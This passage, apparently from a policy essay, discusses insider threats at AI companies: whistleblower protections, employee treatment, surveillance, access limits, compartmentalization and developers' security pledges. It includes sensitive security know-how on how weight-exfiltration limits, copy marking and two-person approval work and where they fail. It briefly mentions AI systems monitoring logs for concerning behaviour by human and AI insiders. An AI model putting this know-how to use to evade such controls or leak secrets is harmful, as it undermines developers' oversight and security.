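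The signers asked companies to drop bans on criticism about risks and to tolerate open criticism as long as it protected trade secrets. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Most contentiously, they asked companies not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed, though they accepted that nobody should release such information unnecessarily.

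Lawmakers have since met some of these demands. The table compares the main American and European rules, including one bill that has not become law.

| Rule | Status | Who is covered | Protected recipients | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trade-secret immunity | In force since 2016 | Anyone, including contractors | Officials and lawyers, in confidence; sealed court filings | Reports of dangers that break no law; dismissal |
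| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues | Most other staff, contractors, the press |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Since 2 August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders | Company channels and authorities; the public in limited circumstances | Dangers that don't breach the Act; staff outside Europe |
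| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill, in a Senate committee as of June 2026 | Current and former employees | Congress, the Justice Department, the person's own employer | The press, outside evaluators |

Someone who tells an official in confidence about a suspected crime is immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law, even if the report contains a training method. But this immunity doesn't stop the company from firing them or excuse breaking into a system to get the evidence.

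SB 53 goes further because it covers some dangers even when no law has been broken. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which broadly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer outside the safety teams who notices the same danger might have no protection under this law, though other California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to the government.

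Europe's rules cover more people and let them go public if they have reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. But the directive works through EU countries' own laws, so an engineer in San Francisco probably couldn't use it to challenge a dismissal there.

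The American bill would fill part of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley's office argues in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that companies' confidentiality and severance agreements discourage people from approaching the government. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill would cover warnings about security holes as well as safety failures, and a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double the lost pay. Its sponsors seem to have in mind reports like the warning about weak security that Leopold Aschenbrenner described giving OpenAI's board. Grassley's office says in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups have written in support, but the bill had not left committee more than a year after its introduction.

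No American rule in the table protects someone who gives secrets to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. This gap matters in practice because OpenAI's 2026 dismissals involved a dispute over contact with evaluators.

These channels could reduce leaks because someone who wants a danger fixed may be satisfied with telling an official who can order a fix, and the official will normally keep the secret. Without that option, the person must either stay silent or go to the press. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records of internal whistleblowing systems at American companies and found that companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. That is encouraging, but they did not count leaks, and well-run companies may simply have both more internal reports and fewer scandals.

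A reporting channel also has to be able to change something. An anonymous hotline would not have helped Blake Lemoine, because Google's managers had already heard his case and he wanted a different answer.

Reporting channels offer nothing to someone who wants to publish weights, serve another country or get rich, but they can help catch such people if colleagues use them to report a suspected thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection in level two of their security scale, and describe it as a way for staff to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal. They don't explicitly present it as an outlet for people worried about the company's own conduct.

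Employers worry that each new recipient could leak a secret, and that an employee may hand over far more than a report needs. A person about to lose their job might also claim to be a whistleblower as a defence. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to the 2024 letter because he thought it would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, which could be dangerous even if they meant well.

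That objection is strongest against publication and weaker against a confidential report to an attorney general. A report of danger almost never has to include the weights. The hard cases are those where the danger lies in the design itself, because the person can hardly explain the problem without describing something a rival would like to know.

### How a company treats its staff

Better treatment might prevent leaks by removing the grievance before it grows. CERT, the Carnegie Mellon programme that studied thefts by departing employees, has examined perceived organisational support, which is employees' belief that their employer values their work, cares about their wellbeing and treats them fairly. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Andrew Moore and other CERT researchers reviewed three insider incidents and ran a small survey of organisations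 with programmes against insider threats. Organisations with more supportive practices tended to report fewer problems with insiders.

The survey can't establish that support was the cause, because an organisation that has just suffered a theft may become more suspicious of its staff. A 1990 study of a different kind of theft, by the psychologist Jerald Greenberg, comes closer. It compared three factories owned by one company, two of which temporarily cut pay by 15%. At one, managers explained the cut at length and expressed regret, and at the other they gave little explanation. Theft rose at both while pay was lower, but much more where managers had explained less. At the third factory, where pay stayed the same, theft barely changed.

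Respectful treatment may reduce theft for gain as well as leaks by people with a cause. An engineer who thinks the company cheated them out of a promotion may feel entitled to take some code. Such treatment is less likely to stop someone whose motive has nothing to do with the employer, such as Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba despite receiving promotions and awards.

Good treatment of staff can conflict with surveillance. At level three, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend software that learns each person's normal behaviour and flags changes, along with random checks of desks and devices. At level four, the security team also combines records of building entries, travel, unusual meetings and the content of communications. Staff with the most sensitive access would have to disclose any relationship that could expose them to coercion.

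Anthropic plans something comparable, which it calls "eyes on everything", for its AI development work. It intends to keep logs of all critical development activities and have AI search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. AI can examine far more activity than a human team could, but it would also generate more false alarms unless it were extremely accurate.

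Monitoring may encourage some of the behaviour it is meant to stop. In an experiment described in *Stripped of Agency*, Chase Thiel and other management researchers told some of about 200 American employees that they would be under electronic surveillance. Those participants were more likely to cheat on a task. The researchers suggest that people who feel watched take less responsibility for their own conduct, and they found that fair treatment weakened the effect. Cheating on a short task is very different from stealing a model, and monitoring can also catch thieves. A developer would probably do better to log access to weights than to read everyone's messages, because staff can see why access is logged.

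### Why limits on access work whatever the motive

Access limits are valuable because a company doesn't need to know why someone might leak a file if that person can't open it. They work against employees motivated by ideology or money and those being blackmailed, and they also reduce what an outside hacker can do with a stolen login.

RAND's 2024 report on model weights describes how this works at level three. The developer keeps the weights on dedicated machines, and the few people with access use software that lets them run or study the model but makes it hard to copy. More than one person must approve sensitive operations, which the security team monitors. An outside team regularly tries to defeat the controls, including by acting as an insider would.

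The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens. Others thought such a reduction unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND's partial answer is to limit what the software lets people do rather than how many people have access, since a researcher who can query a model but not copy it is less of a risk.

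Requiring two people to approve an action can make it much harder for one person to leak. Suppose one employee in 2,000 would misuse their access. If an action needed approval from two employees picked at random, the chance that both would misuse their access would be about one in four million.

Real approvers aren't picked at random. They may be friends, may approve requests without reading them, or may be as trusting as the colleagues who gave Snowden their login credentials. A person with a cause may also find an ally on a team where many people share it. A mercenary who wants an accomplice has to propose a crime and split the money, although some thieves in CERT's cases did recruit colleagues into rival start-ups.

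### Why weights are easier to protect than insights

A model's large size makes it harder to steal. If hardware limits the servers holding a one-terabyte model to sending out 10 gigabytes a day, copying out the whole model would take 100 days. At the same rate, a two-page description of a training method, about five kilobytes, would get out in less than a tenth of a second, and an employee could memorize it anyway.

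RAND includes hardware limits of this kind at level four. Some of its experts considered output limits extremely useful. Others argued that such limits don't work and would severely harm legitimate use, since a popular model has to output a lot of text.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartments to protect insights, which means dividing secrets into groups and giving each person only those their work requires. In their example, an imaginary company's training team has found a much cheaper way to train models. Dr. Chen, who works on data, needs to know how the method depends on the mix of training data.

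With no compartments, a colleague pastes the entire method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level two, the training team's leader sends her only a summary, but only good sense stops the leader from sending more. At level three, each compartment has a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement. Someone cleared for the training compartment writes a summary that omits the method. The system logs the transfer and alerts the security team because those two groups have never exchanged material before.

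At level four, two people must approve the transfer, and Dr. Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her as the recipient. The developer can also give different people slightly altered versions of a training method, so that it can trace a leaked version to its source. At level five, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in the other compartment, and two people carry the summary on a storage device to a handover point.

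Compartmentalization limits how much any one person can leak, but it can't stop the inventor of a method from explaining it to a new employer. Marking each person's copy of a document doesn't help much there either, because someone who describes an idea in their own words doesn't reproduce the mark. Marking is more useful against someone who sends a document to a reporter, though reporters who know about such marks can avoid publishing the original.

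### What developers promise about insiders

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its ASL-3 security standard is supposed to stop. The standard applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

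Anthropic defined "sophisticated" insiders by their access, not their skill. The term covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. These are the insiders best placed to steal the weights, and critics complained that there might be hundreds of them.

In its first risk report under the current policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that defending against such people needs "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) quote that admission in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, where they argue that developers should tell regulators more about their defences against insiders.

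The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets a more ambitious goal for the industry. Once AI dramatically accelerates AI research, developers should be able to argue that even a malicious insider with the greatest possible access could not use their models to cause a catastrophe. Controls would have to apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting such industry-wide recommendations alone. In an amended securities filing in November, Anthropic said it had already reached the relevant threshold, based mainly on what it expects from future models.

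Other companies' promises are harder to compare. Delaney and colleagues quote a requirement in OpenAI's framework that safeguards withstand malicious actors inside and outside the company. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels, starting at level two for some. RAND does not count insiders among the threats that level two is meant to stop, so a promise to meet that level offers little assurance against leaks by staff.

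The law adds only a little protection. According to Delaney and colleagues, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must protect against insider threats. California and New York require developers to describe how they manage the risks of using models internally and to follow their own plans, but set no minimum standard for those plans. Delaney and colleagues recommend that each developer tell regulators approximately how many people have each level of access, including those who can use versions of a model with fewer safety filters. They would keep this information confidential because a malicious insider could use it as a guide.

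Developers may also need government help to decide whom to trust with the most sensitive access. Gekker and colleagues list vetting adapted to that purpose as a priority for cooperation between governments and AI companies. Delaney and colleagues warn that even excellent vetting would not eliminate the risk, especially from foreign agents.

### What access limits cost

The measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe begin to slow people down at level three, where researchers can't use their own devices or plug in a memory stick without special permission, and the company may restrict copying text between programs. At level four, staff may use remote access only from approved fixed locations, and those working with sensitive insights can't use AI coding assistants hosted by another company. At level five, they may have to live on site.

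The experts in that study mostly agreed that strong measures were effective and expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost in a particular company. Compartments are especially awkward for AI research because a good idea about data may depend on an idea about model design that somebody else is keeping secret. The most restrictive level would also limit some insights to people with a national security clearance, which could exclude many of the foreign researchers at AI companies.

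Limits on access may hinder safety researchers more than most staff. To judge whether a model is dangerous, they may need to know how the company trained it, test versions without the usual safeguards and discuss their findings with outside evaluators. A rule that gives each person only the access their job requires can still allow this, but if a project's managers decide what a safety researcher's job requires, they can keep the project's critics from seeing the evidence.

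The same limits can undermine lawful reporting, because employees can't warn a regulator about test results they haven't seen. Anthropic addresses this by promising to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Sharing them this widely makes a leak more likely, but it also makes it more likely that someone inside would notice if the company published a misleading version.
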